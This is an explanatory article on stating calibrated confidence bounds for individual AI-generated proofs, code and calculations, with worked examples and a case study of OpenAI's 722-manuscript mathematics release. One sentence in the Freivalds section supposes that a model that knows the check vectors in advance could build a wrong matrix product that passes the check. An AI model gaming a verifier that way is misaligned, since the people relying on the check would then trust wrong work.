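# Calibrated Confidence Bounds for Individual AI-Generated Technical Outputs

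## What a confidence bound on a single output says

AI systems produce proofs, code patches, engineering calculations and numerical predictions, some of which look correct but are wrong. A confidence bound is a stated limit on the probability that one such output is wrong, or on the size of its error, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. Most of the theory comes from statistics and weather forecasting, where forecasters have long compared their stated probabilities with the actual weather.

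A bound of this kind concerns one answer. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) uses "uncertainty" for the spread of possible answers to a problem, "consistency" for the stability of a model's behaviour over several attempts, and "confidence" for how strongly the signals point to one specific answer being correct.

### Three statements about one calculation

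In an invented case, an engineer asks a language model how far a steel beam will sag. The beam spans 6 metres, rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The model applies the textbook formula and returns 13.9 millimetres at the middle. The design allows up to 16.7 millimetres.

This answer could come with a probability that the calculation is right, such as 0.9. "Right" would need a definition, for instance that no step is invalid and the result is within 2% of the correct one. The probability doesn't measure how large the error would be if the answer were wrong. The correct sag might be 14.5 millimetres, or it might be 139 millimetres if the calculation contains a unit error.

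Another kind of bound is an interval, such as a statement that the correct value lies between 12.8 and 15.0 millimetres at 90% coverage. Coverage is the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the correct value. The engineer can act on this interval because all of it is below 16.7 millimetres. But the interval applies only to the final number, so a derivation with two mistakes that cancel can still give a value inside it.

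The remaining statement is a guarantee that at most 5% of the calculations a rule accepts are wrong. The rule gives each output an error score, which should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. It accepts outputs whose score falls below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for language models that judge pairs of answers, defines the guaranteed quantity as the expected fraction of incorrect judgments among those accepted. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the idea to any bounded measure of harm, so a guarantee could instead limit the average size of the error among accepted outputs.

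The guarantee often has two numbers, α and δ. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) starts from the version P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where R is the error rate among accepted answers and α is the limit on it. The δ allows for the possibility that the past cases used to set the threshold were, by chance, unrepresentative. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the procedure should produce a rule with an error rate above 10% at most one time in twenty.

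This guarantee applies to the rule as a whole, so a beam calculation that barely passes has the same 5% bound as one that passes easily. The guarantee also doesn't determine how many outputs pass, and a very poor model can meet the limit if the rule rejects nearly everything it produces. When Salem and colleagues set a 10% limit on multiple-choice science questions, their baseline threshold let the small model Qwen3-4B answer 85% of them, but let Gemma-3-4B, also a small model, answer only 29%.

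*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that, in selective prediction generally, a threshold chosen by feel carries no guarantee. In the same science-question experiment, with a fixed threshold, 13.6% of the answers Llama-3.1-8B gave were wrong, which is over the 10% limit. The model's stated confidence is no safer as a starting point. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assigned up to 60% confidence to some of their own wrong answers, but close to zero when the same kind of wrong answer came from the user.

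### Ground truth, calibration set, exchangeability

All three statements depend on past outputs that somebody has checked. Ground truth is the verdict that a source people trust more than the model gives on an output. For the beam, that source could be a second engineer's hand calculation, an established structural program or a load test on the real beam. These sources can disagree because the load test measures a beam whose supports give a little, whereas the formula assumes rigid supports. Ermilova and colleagues add that many questions have no stable ground truth, because accepted practice in a field such as medicine changes over time.

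A calibration set is a collection of outputs with known ground truth, used to convert error scores into bounds. The engineer's firm might keep 500 earlier AI-written calculations, each with its error score and a record of whether it was correct.

Exchangeability is the assumption that lets us use those 500 cases to set a bound for the new one. The old and new cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so that nothing distinguishes the new case except its missing verdict. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that the usual way of building intervals from held-out errors requires no other assumption about the data, and the model can be good or bad. Exchangeability fails easily, for example if the firm switches to a newer model, if the 500 cases were textbook exercises and the new one comes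 from a building site, or if engineers only ask for a bound when a result already looks odd.

When past and future cases come from one population, a sample of a few hundred is usually enough to detect a large calibration error. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, derives a bound on the share of possible samples that would be misleading. If a system's stated probabilities are 20 percentage points too high on average over the whole population, at most about 10% of all possible samples of 200 cases would show a gap under 5 points. For samples of 500, the bound drops to 0.4%.

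### A probability about one output is a claim about a class

The beam calculation is either right or wrong. According to Höltgen, the 0.9 attached to it comes from a prediction method, as every probability does. The method first reduces the situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. Someone who keeps different features gets a different number, and neither person has got a fact about the beam wrong.

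In an invented example, 90% of all checked calculations in the firm's archive were right, compared with 96% of the beam calculations and 70% of the calculations whose input mixed metric and imperial units. The new case is a beam calculation with mixed units, so it belongs to all three groups. Only six archived cases match it on both counts. Five of them were right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to above 99%.

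A stated probability is meant to hold over some population, called its reference class, and the difficulty of choosing that population is the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a well-known example about Alfred, a man at a rodeo where most people sneaked in without paying. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99 if the reference class is all attendees, 0.1 if it is former Boy Scouts, and 0.33 if it is Canadians. Alfred is the only attendee who is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian, so narrowing the class to fit him exactly leaves no data to average.

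More data of the same kind would not remove the problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare a world where each day has a 50% chance of rain with one where a randomly chosen half of the days were fixed in advance as rainy. Rainfall records look the same in both. Similarly, a firm whose AI calculations are right half of the time cannot tell from records of which ones were right alone whether each calculation had a 50% chance of being wrong or whether half were certain to be wrong.

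Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem also arise for the main rivals to the frequency interpretation of probability, including the view of probability as personal belief. *On Individual Risk* (2014) surveys several ways to define the risk of a single case and finds each inadequate, but it keeps a practical test. Anyone can compare a forecaster's probabilities with actual frequencies over many cases, and discount the forecaster if they do not match.

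Having many outputs also makes it possible to reconcile estimators that disagree. Suppose one estimator relies on the topic and gives 0.96 for beam calculations with mixed units, while another relies on the units and gives 0.70. Roth and colleagues propose collecting the cases on which the two disagree and measuring how often those outputs are right. If the firm checks 200 more of these and finds 85% right, it has refuted both estimators and can correct both. Repeating this lowers error and must end with two estimators that agree on almost all cases, though the probabilities they agree on may not be the true ones. Roth and colleagues suggest having experts examine the few cases still in dispute. For a single output of an unusual kind, the ambiguity remains, so the honest course is to state the class next to the number.

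### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs given a probability of 80% are right. Formally, P(right | stated probability r) = r for every r the system uses. Discrimination is the ability to rank right outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

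A system that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every output is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user find the 30% that are wrong. Scores can also rank correct answers above incorrect ones perfectly and still be far too high, as *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows with a two-answer example.

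The difference affects which outputs are worth checking. Suppose that checking an output incurs a loss of 1 unit and always finds any error, while a missed error incurs a loss of 4. Then checking lowers the expected loss whenever the chance of error exceeds 25%. The table applies this rule to four invented systems, each right on 70 of 100 outputs. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

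| Stated probability of being right | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score | Cost per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every output | yes | 0.50 | 0.21 | 100 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.5 for half | yes | 0.74 | 0.17 | 70 |
| 1 for right outputs, 0 for wrong | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30 |
| 0.99 for right outputs, 0.95 for wrong | no | 1.00 | 0.27 | 120 |

With the constant 0.7, the user checks everything. In the bottom row, the user checks nothing, because even the wrong outputs have confidence high enough to skip checking, and incurs the loss from all 30 errors. The scores in that row still rank every correct output above every wrong one, so a calibration set would turn them into the ideal system one row up. Calibration can't do this for the constant 0.7, because it gives every output the same score.

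Statisticians separate the two properties by splitting the Brier score into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability measures the calibration error, resolution measures how much success rates differ from the overall average across groups with different scores, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are right. The constant system gets 0 − 0 + 0.21, and the one with two levels gets 0 − 0.04 + 0.21.

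Real confidence signals can also be well calibrated yet poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's verbal confidence, a measure of behavioural consensus and an internal signal. Their calibration errors lay between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to distinguish statistically, but behavioural consensus had more than twice the resolution of verbal confidence. This comparison is rough because each signal covered a somewhat different set of questions. The contrast was starker in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), where classifiers meant to predict a rare failure had calibration errors under 0.02 but AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.66, having learned little beyond the base rate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports datasets on which right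 and wrong answers received similar confidence.

The timing of a confidence estimate can also matter. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50 before it solved them and 0.79 afterwards.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has a discrimination (AUROC) of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The published values they reviewed mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, but those are for factual questions that models answered without tools. Technical work may well do better, because a code patch or a proof often allows outside checks that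 an obscure factual question does not, but the same trade-off between errors and discarded correct answers applies.

### Average coverage can hide a bad group

Suppose the firm's intervals contain the true value for 95% of the easy calculations, which make up 80% of the work, and for 70% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A claim of 90% coverage is then true, but it misleads an engineer with a hard calculation, for which coverage is only 70%.

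Barber and colleagues call a guarantee that holds on average marginal coverage, and one that holds case by case conditional coverage. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients.

When the features of a case vary continuously, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every kind of case without either making assumptions about the data or giving intervals of infinite expected length. This is because a finite archive cannot rule out a sudden change in behaviour at exactly the kind of case at hand.

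A weaker demand is 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases, whatever defines the subgroup. A crude way to get this is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of cases, fell into one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. But those intervals are very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. Later work, which *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews, mostly looks for other ways to relax the demand.

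The workable compromise is to name the groups beforehand and collect calibration cases for each. Guarantees on accepted outputs need this as much as intervals do. Salem and colleagues found that after a shift in the mix of easy and hard questions, a single threshold broke its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Thresholds by difficulty group had a price even without any shift. With Qwen3-4B the error rate among accepted answers fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48%. These were small models on multiple-choice tests, and the authors formed the difficulty groups from the model's own scores, so the sizes may not carry over to engineering work. (The single threshold still failed when they took the difficulty from another model.)

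### The order of the work

Building a bound starts with deciding what counts as an error and who or what will supply the ground truth. Each output then gets an error score, which can come from the model's own signals, a separately trained predictor or other models. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks if they tend to make the same mistakes. A calibration set is then used to convert the score into a probability, an interval or an acceptance threshold. Before anyone relies on the result, it must prove accurate on new checked cases, both overall and in the groups that matter. The checking must continue during use because models and tasks change.

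## Defining an error and obtaining ground truth

Before counting errors, including for a confidence bound, people have to settle what one unit is, what makes it wrong and which outputs belong in the count. For example, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which an unreleased model had largely written. It withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Dividing 3 by 722 gives 0.4%, but it would be a mistake to treat that as the share of manuscripts that were wrong, because the division settles none of these questions.

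### The unit

Errors can be counted by manuscript, by argument or by family of related manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, and that a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. Retraction Watch reports that the withdrawals came from a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. That is three errors if counted by manuscript but one if counted by argument. If one of two alternative proofs in a family fails, a manuscript is wrong, but the family's main theorem still stands.

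The share of the release that a computer has checked also depends on the unit counted. Many of the results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relays a report in The Verge, gives the count as 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) applies the same 42% to the 372 problems, which would be 156. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone whether a particular problem has a machine-checked solution.

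### What counts as an error

Besides the three withdrawals, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts. Retraction Watch lists the changes as proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one correction to an obsolete citation. The corrected statements may have been false originally, but the obsolete citation didn't make any theorem false. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) relays a stronger claim from The Conversation, that some of the corrected papers had flaws that invalidated their conclusions. The number of manuscripts known to have contained an error therefore ranges from 3 to 17, depending on the definition of an error. Leech and colleagues say such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

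There are at least two sensible ways to define an error in a proof. Under a strict definition, the output is wrong if any step is invalid as written. Under a lenient one, it is wrong only if the theorem is false or nobody can repair the proof without a new idea. A model could have an error rate of 20% under the strict definition and 3% under the lenient one, and a bound built for one gives little information about the other. A person who wants to cite the theorem probably cares about the lenient definition, while someone who plans to reuse the method of proof needs the strict one.

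An output can also be mathematically correct and still include a false claim. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, a set of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had taken the problems' "open" status from a website run by Thomas Bloom, where the word means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The announcement would have been wrong even if all ten solutions were correct, because they weren't new. If a bound is meant to cover novelty, its definition of an error has to include false claims of novelty, and its ground truth has to include a literature search.

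### Which outputs are in the count

Unpublished outputs can affect an error rate as much as published ones. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published as manuscripts the results it judged significant enough. The error rate of the published manuscripts is therefore no guide to the next answer that comes straight from the model. The rule for which outputs to count should also cover unfinished answers, refusals and repeated attempts. A model will usually look worse when it gets one attempt at each problem than when a person picks the best of its five attempts.

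For the engineering firm in the earlier example, one unit is one calculation, exactly as the model first returns it. A calculation is wrong if any step is invalid or if its final value differs by more than 2% from the structural program's value for the same inputs. The count includes every calculation that engineers request between January and June, and an unfinished calculation counts as wrong. The firm should write this definition down before it looks at any verdicts, because afterwards people can too easily reclassify an embarrassing error as a matter of presentation.

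### What each source of ground truth establishes

No source of ground truth answers every question about an output.

| Source | What a pass establishes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the stated axioms | Translating the statement and the proof into formal language | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Tests | The code behaves as required on the tested inputs | Writing the tests, after which each run is cheap | Tests miss a bug, or demand something the task never asked for |
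| Experiment | One real system behaved as predicted, within measurement error | Equipment, material and time | The experiment has different conditions from the prediction |
| Expert review | A competent person found no error | Days to months of scarce attention | The expert misses an error, or can't follow the argument |

A **proof assistant** such as Lean is the most reliable of these for checking whether a proof establishes a formal statement. A small core program checks that each step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. But somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. If an author wants to prove that two natural numbers a and b are equal and writes the claim as a − b = 0, Lean will accept a correct proof, but the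 proof only establishes that a is no larger than b. An author can also add an unproved assumption as an axiom, so the reader should have Lean list the axioms that a proof uses.

As of 10 October, no one had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues. The risk of a mismatch varies by result. The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model's paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A mathematician can compare nine lines with the intended claim in minutes. Checking is harder when a statement needs dozens of new definitions,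 because any of them could contain a mistake.

Translating a proof into a formal language takes time, although models now do much of it. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. A formal proof also can't settle a dispute about research misconduct. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts still accused it of research misconduct, according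 to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

Tests are the usual ground truth for code, but they can pass incorrect code and fail correct code. Suppose a model writes a function to compute the sag of a beam, and the tests use only metric inputs. The function can pass every test and still give a wrong answer in feet and pounds. A test can also reject a correct function, for example by requiring error-message wording that the task never specified. More tests will catch more incorrect functions but can also reject more correct ones.

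An **experiment** is the only one of the four that compares a prediction with the physical world, but its precision limits which errors it can detect. The firm's definition allows a deviation of 2%, which is about 0.28 millimetres for a beam that sags by 13.9 millimetres. A load test with a measurement error of 0.5 millimetres can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one at that threshold, but it would easily reveal a unit error that made the answer ten times too large. The firm would have to buy a better gauge, widen the tolerance or use the structural program for this question.

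**Expert review** can cover almost anything, including whether a result is new and whether the question was the right one. It is also slow, and it needs a text that an expert can read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the October paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and couldn't say whether the proof was right. An evaluator should record such a case as "undecided", since counting it as wrong would treat unclear writing as a mathematical error, and dropping it would remove what may be the hardest cases.

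### A check with a known error

Some outputs can be checked by a method whose own error rate can be derived mathematically. The classic example is checking the product of two n × n matrices (tables of numbers with n rows and n columns). Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with far less work.

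Suppose an AI system returns C as the product of A and B. The checker draws a random column vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two are equal for every r, so a difference proves that C is wrong.

A wrong product can still pass by luck. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors. Since C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. The product passes only if Dr = 0, and entry i of Dr equals d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Suppose we hold every entry of r fixed except rⱼ. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr by d, which isn't zero, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each value has probability 1/2, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

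A small case shows that the limit is tight. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the model returns 51 instead of 50, the check misses the error exactly when the second entry of r is 0, which happens half the time.

Each repeat of the check with an independent vector multiplies the probabilities of missing an error, so a wrong product passes 20 checks with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. For n = 1,000, direct multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while each check takes at most 3 million, so all 20 take at most 6% as many.

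The 2⁻²⁰ is the probability that a wrong product passes the check. The user wants the probability that a product is wrong given that it passed, which also depends on the base rate of wrong products. If 30% of the model's products are wrong, then at most 0.3 × 2⁻²⁰ of all products are wrong and pass, while 70% are right and pass. The probability that a passing product is wrong is therefore at most about 0.4 in a million. The base rate hardly matters in practice with a check this strong, but it matters a great deal with a weak one.

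The guarantee holds only if the vectors are independent of the output and the arithmetic is exact. A model given the vectors beforehand could construct a wrong product that passes. With ordinary rounding, the two sides differ slightly even for a correct product, so the checker has to allow a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance can go undetected. The check also does not show whether A and B were the right matrices to multiply. Few technical outputs allow a check like this, but where one exists, it gives a bound on the individual output without a calibration set.

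### Who found the errors in the October manuscripts

Reports disagree about who noticed the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it discovered the problems during an internal audit. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that the company detected the error, and Retraction Watch attributes its description of the error to OpenAI's announcement. A later Infobae article cites Scientific American as reporting that the withdrawals came after experts detected a significant error. Mint gives both versions in one article. Fakti.bg and Mint cite a Nature report only for the scale of the release and the reactions to it.

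OpenAI probably found the sign error itself, though the only evidence for the internal audit is the company's own account. That account is the only one that describes how the error was found, and none of the others names an outside mathematician who found it. The two versions may not conflict, since the "experts" could have been OpenAI's staff or people it consulted.

What the count of three errors means depends on who found them. Outside readers look at the papers that interest them, while a company can check any manuscripts it likes, perhaps with its own models. In either case, the number of errors found depends on how many manuscripts they examined and how carefully. OpenAI has not reported this information for its audit.

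### Why 3/722 is not an error rate

An error rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of outputs checked. In 3/722, the denominator includes hundreds of manuscripts that nobody outside OpenAI had read when the three were withdrawn. If reviewers had properly checked only 50 manuscripts and found 3 wrong, the error rate among those would be 6%, compared with 0.4% if they had checked all 722. The 0.4% is a valid lower bound for the full set because at least three of the manuscripts were wrong at publication.

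People who know the field expect the number to rise. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks that most of the results will prove correct or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up. OpenAI also warns that some of the unformalised results could have problems.

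The manuscripts also don't fail independently. One sign error invalidated three of them. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new and unconfirmed results from the same release. Four other papers cite the zeta function result. Finding one error can therefore add several manuscripts to the count of wrong ones, and the 722 manuscripts provide less information about the model's reliability than 722 unrelated ones would.

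The model's accuracy isn't 372/4,000 either, which is about 9% and is the number of result families divided by the number of problems posed. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%, and OpenAI may have chosen not to publish some correct but minor results. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help in estimating how often it succeeds. To judge whether the model could detect its own failures, evaluators would also need its wrong answers and whatever confidence it attached to them.

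A usable error rate for the release would require a random sample. The 300 formalised results need a comparison of statements, which is fairly quick. For the remaining 419 manuscripts, somebody could draw 60 at random, at most one from each family, and pay two experts to read each in full. If the experts found no errors in 60 independent cases, the error rate in the sampled population would be below about 5% with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would produce 60 clean papers less than one time in twenty. Taking at most one paper per family avoids counting the same mistake repeatedly, but it overrepresents small families, so the analysis would have to correct for that.

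Experts reading the papers that interest them can't replace such a sample. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his specialty, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. Experts will find errors first in the papers that interest them, so a mistake in an obscure paper could remain for years.

### First Proof

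Eight months earlier, OpenAI had made a smaller set of claims in a form much closer to a confidence bound. First Proof is a challenge of ten research-level mathematics problems set by experts in the relevant fields. OpenAI released attempts at all ten on 14 February 2026. Six days later, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of them, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had "a high chance of being correct". It had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably right, but after reading the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, it believed the attempt was wrong. Several others were still under review.

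Here the unit is clear (one attempt at one problem), and other people chose the problems, so OpenAI couldn't leave out the ones where its model did badly. The statement also names the individual outputs OpenAI is confident about, so anyone can check the claim later. In the October release, OpenAI warned in general terms that unformalised results could contain errors, but didn't grade individual manuscripts in this way.

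But nobody can test the calibration of "a high chance", and even with precise probabilities, six attempts would be far too few to distinguish a good forecaster from an overconfident one. Suppose OpenAI had given each attempt a 0.9 probability of being correct. If that figure were accurate and the attempts failed independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%, so the failure of problem 2 would be no surprise. If the true probability were only 0.6, there would still be a 23% chance of at most one failure.

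The model also had human help with its attempts. OpenAI says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising earlier, asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after expert feedback, and chose the best of a few attempts for some problems. The company describes the process as less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Any resulting success rate therefore measures the model together with those people, and a user who only has the model should expect a lower one.

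Ground truth from experts can change, as the verdict on problem 2 did within a week of publication. An archive of checked outputs should record who gave each verdict and when, so that if a verdict is corrected, every bound that relied on it can be updated.

### Errors in answer keys

Benchmarks are an attractive source of calibration cases because they already come with verdicts, but some of those verdicts are wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to write patches for 500 real software problems and counts a patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), a page by the research institute Epoch AI, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

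OpenAI had selected problems on which models did badly, and flawed tests are one reason for doing badly, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the 500 with flawed tests, because the other 362 could contain some too. If those 82 sets of tests rejected every correct patch, a model that solved all 500 problems would score about 84%.

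Mathematics has the same problem. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with definite answers. In June 2026 it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in the collection, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest part, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. Specialists contributed these problems, and they had become a standard measure of progress, so a firm that assembles its own answer key in a few weeks shouldn't assume that its key is more accurate.

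Wrong verdicts distort the measured error rate most when the model is good. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of cases and the answer key is independently wrong on 5% of cases. Nearly all the cases with a wrong key will look like model errors, so the measured error rate will be about 6%. A bound built from this key will be far too pessimistic, and the firm may reject a model that is more accurate than the firm's own records. The measured rate can instead be too low if the model learned from the same mistaken source as the key, because the errors they share won't be counted.

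When models are strong, most mistakes in the answer key show up where the model and the key disagree, so a practical remedy is to re-examine those cases. But doing only this biases the results in the model's favour, because it corrects verdicts that wrongly count against the model and leaves those that wrongly favour it. The auditor should therefore also re-examine a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

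### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Most checkers are much weaker than Lean or Freivalds' check. When Information Age asked ChatGPT about the October results, it described at least one of the prominent ones as "a serious hallucination". How useful such a verdict is depends on how often ChatGPT rejects correct proofs and how often it accepts wrong ones. If both rates are known, a simple calculation recovers the real share of correct outputs from its verdicts.

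Suppose that an AI judge passes 80% of a model's outputs. Earlier tests against trusted verdicts showed that it passes 95% of right outputs and fails 70% of wrong ones, which means that it passes the other 30% of wrong ones. Let a be the true share of right outputs. The passes come from right outputs and from wrong ones, so

0.80 = 0.95 × a + 0.30 × (1 − a).

Solving for a gives 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the general formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With pass rate p, a share s of right outputs that pass and a share t of wrong outputs that fail, it reads

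a = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

The same numbers give the probability that a single output is right. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 769 are right, and 731 of those pass. Of the 231 wrong ones, 69 pass. An output that passes is therefore right with probability 731/800, or 91%, and one that fails is right with probability 19%. A pass is useful evidence because it raises confidence from 77% to 91%, but it still leaves a 9% chance that the output is wrong.

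The correction makes the estimate less certain. It multiplies any error in the pass rate by 1/0.65, or about 1.5, and the judge's own rates are estimates that add further error. If the pass rate comes from 1,000 outputs and the firm measured the judge on 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, a 95% interval for the true accuracy is roughly 70% to 84%. As s + t approaches 1, the judge's verdicts become unrelated to correctness and the denominator approaches zero, so the formula breaks down.

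The central assumption is that the judge's error rates are the same on the new outputs as on the outputs used to measure those rates. This often fails when the model improves, because the mistakes that remain tend to be subtler. If the judge now catches only 50% of wrong outputs, a pass rate of 80% implies an accuracy of 67%, ten points lower than before. The assumption also fails when the judge and the model share misconceptions, which are discussed in a later section. Most violations produce a plausible estimate with no sign of a problem, but occasionally the result is impossible. With the original error rates, a pass rate below 30% would imply a negative accuracy, so either the sample is small or the assumed rates are wrong.

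### Many AI judgements and few trusted labels

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a general way to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. To estimate accuracy, an evaluator has the judge assess every output, obtains trusted verdicts for a random sample of them, and uses the sample to correct the judge's average. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to borrow the judge's error rates from another population.

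In an invented case, the judge assesses 10,000 calculations and passes 80%. Engineers check 300 of a separate random sample from the same work, which the judge also assesses. In this sample the judge failed 12 calculations that were right and passed 21 that were wrong. It was too generous by 9 cases out of 300, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected accuracy is 80% − 3% = 77%. Written as a formula,

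accuracy = (average judge verdict on all outputs) + (average of trusted verdict − judge verdict on the sample),

where a verdict is 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

In the sample, 231 of the 300 calculations were right, so the engineers' verdicts alone also give 77%, with a 95% margin of about 4.8 points either way. Adding the judge reduces the margin to about 3.8 points. Without the judge, the engineers would have had to check about 470 calculations to get the same precision. A better judge that disagreed with them in only 6 of the 300 cases would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points, which the engineers alone could match only by checking more than 2,000 calculations.

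The gain depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. A bad judge can make the interval wider than the trusted verdicts alone would, since its mistakes add noise. A later version of the method deals with this by giving the judge a weight, estimated from the data, that falls towards zero if the judge is useless.

This method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy and allows for systematic bias. It requires the trusted verdicts to be correct and the checked outputs to be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. If some kinds of output were more likely to be selected, the evaluator can reweight the sample, provided that every output's chance of selection is known and above zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction takes less work because it needs no new trusted verdicts once the judge's error rates are known, but it relies entirely on those rates also applying to the outputs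 being evaluated.

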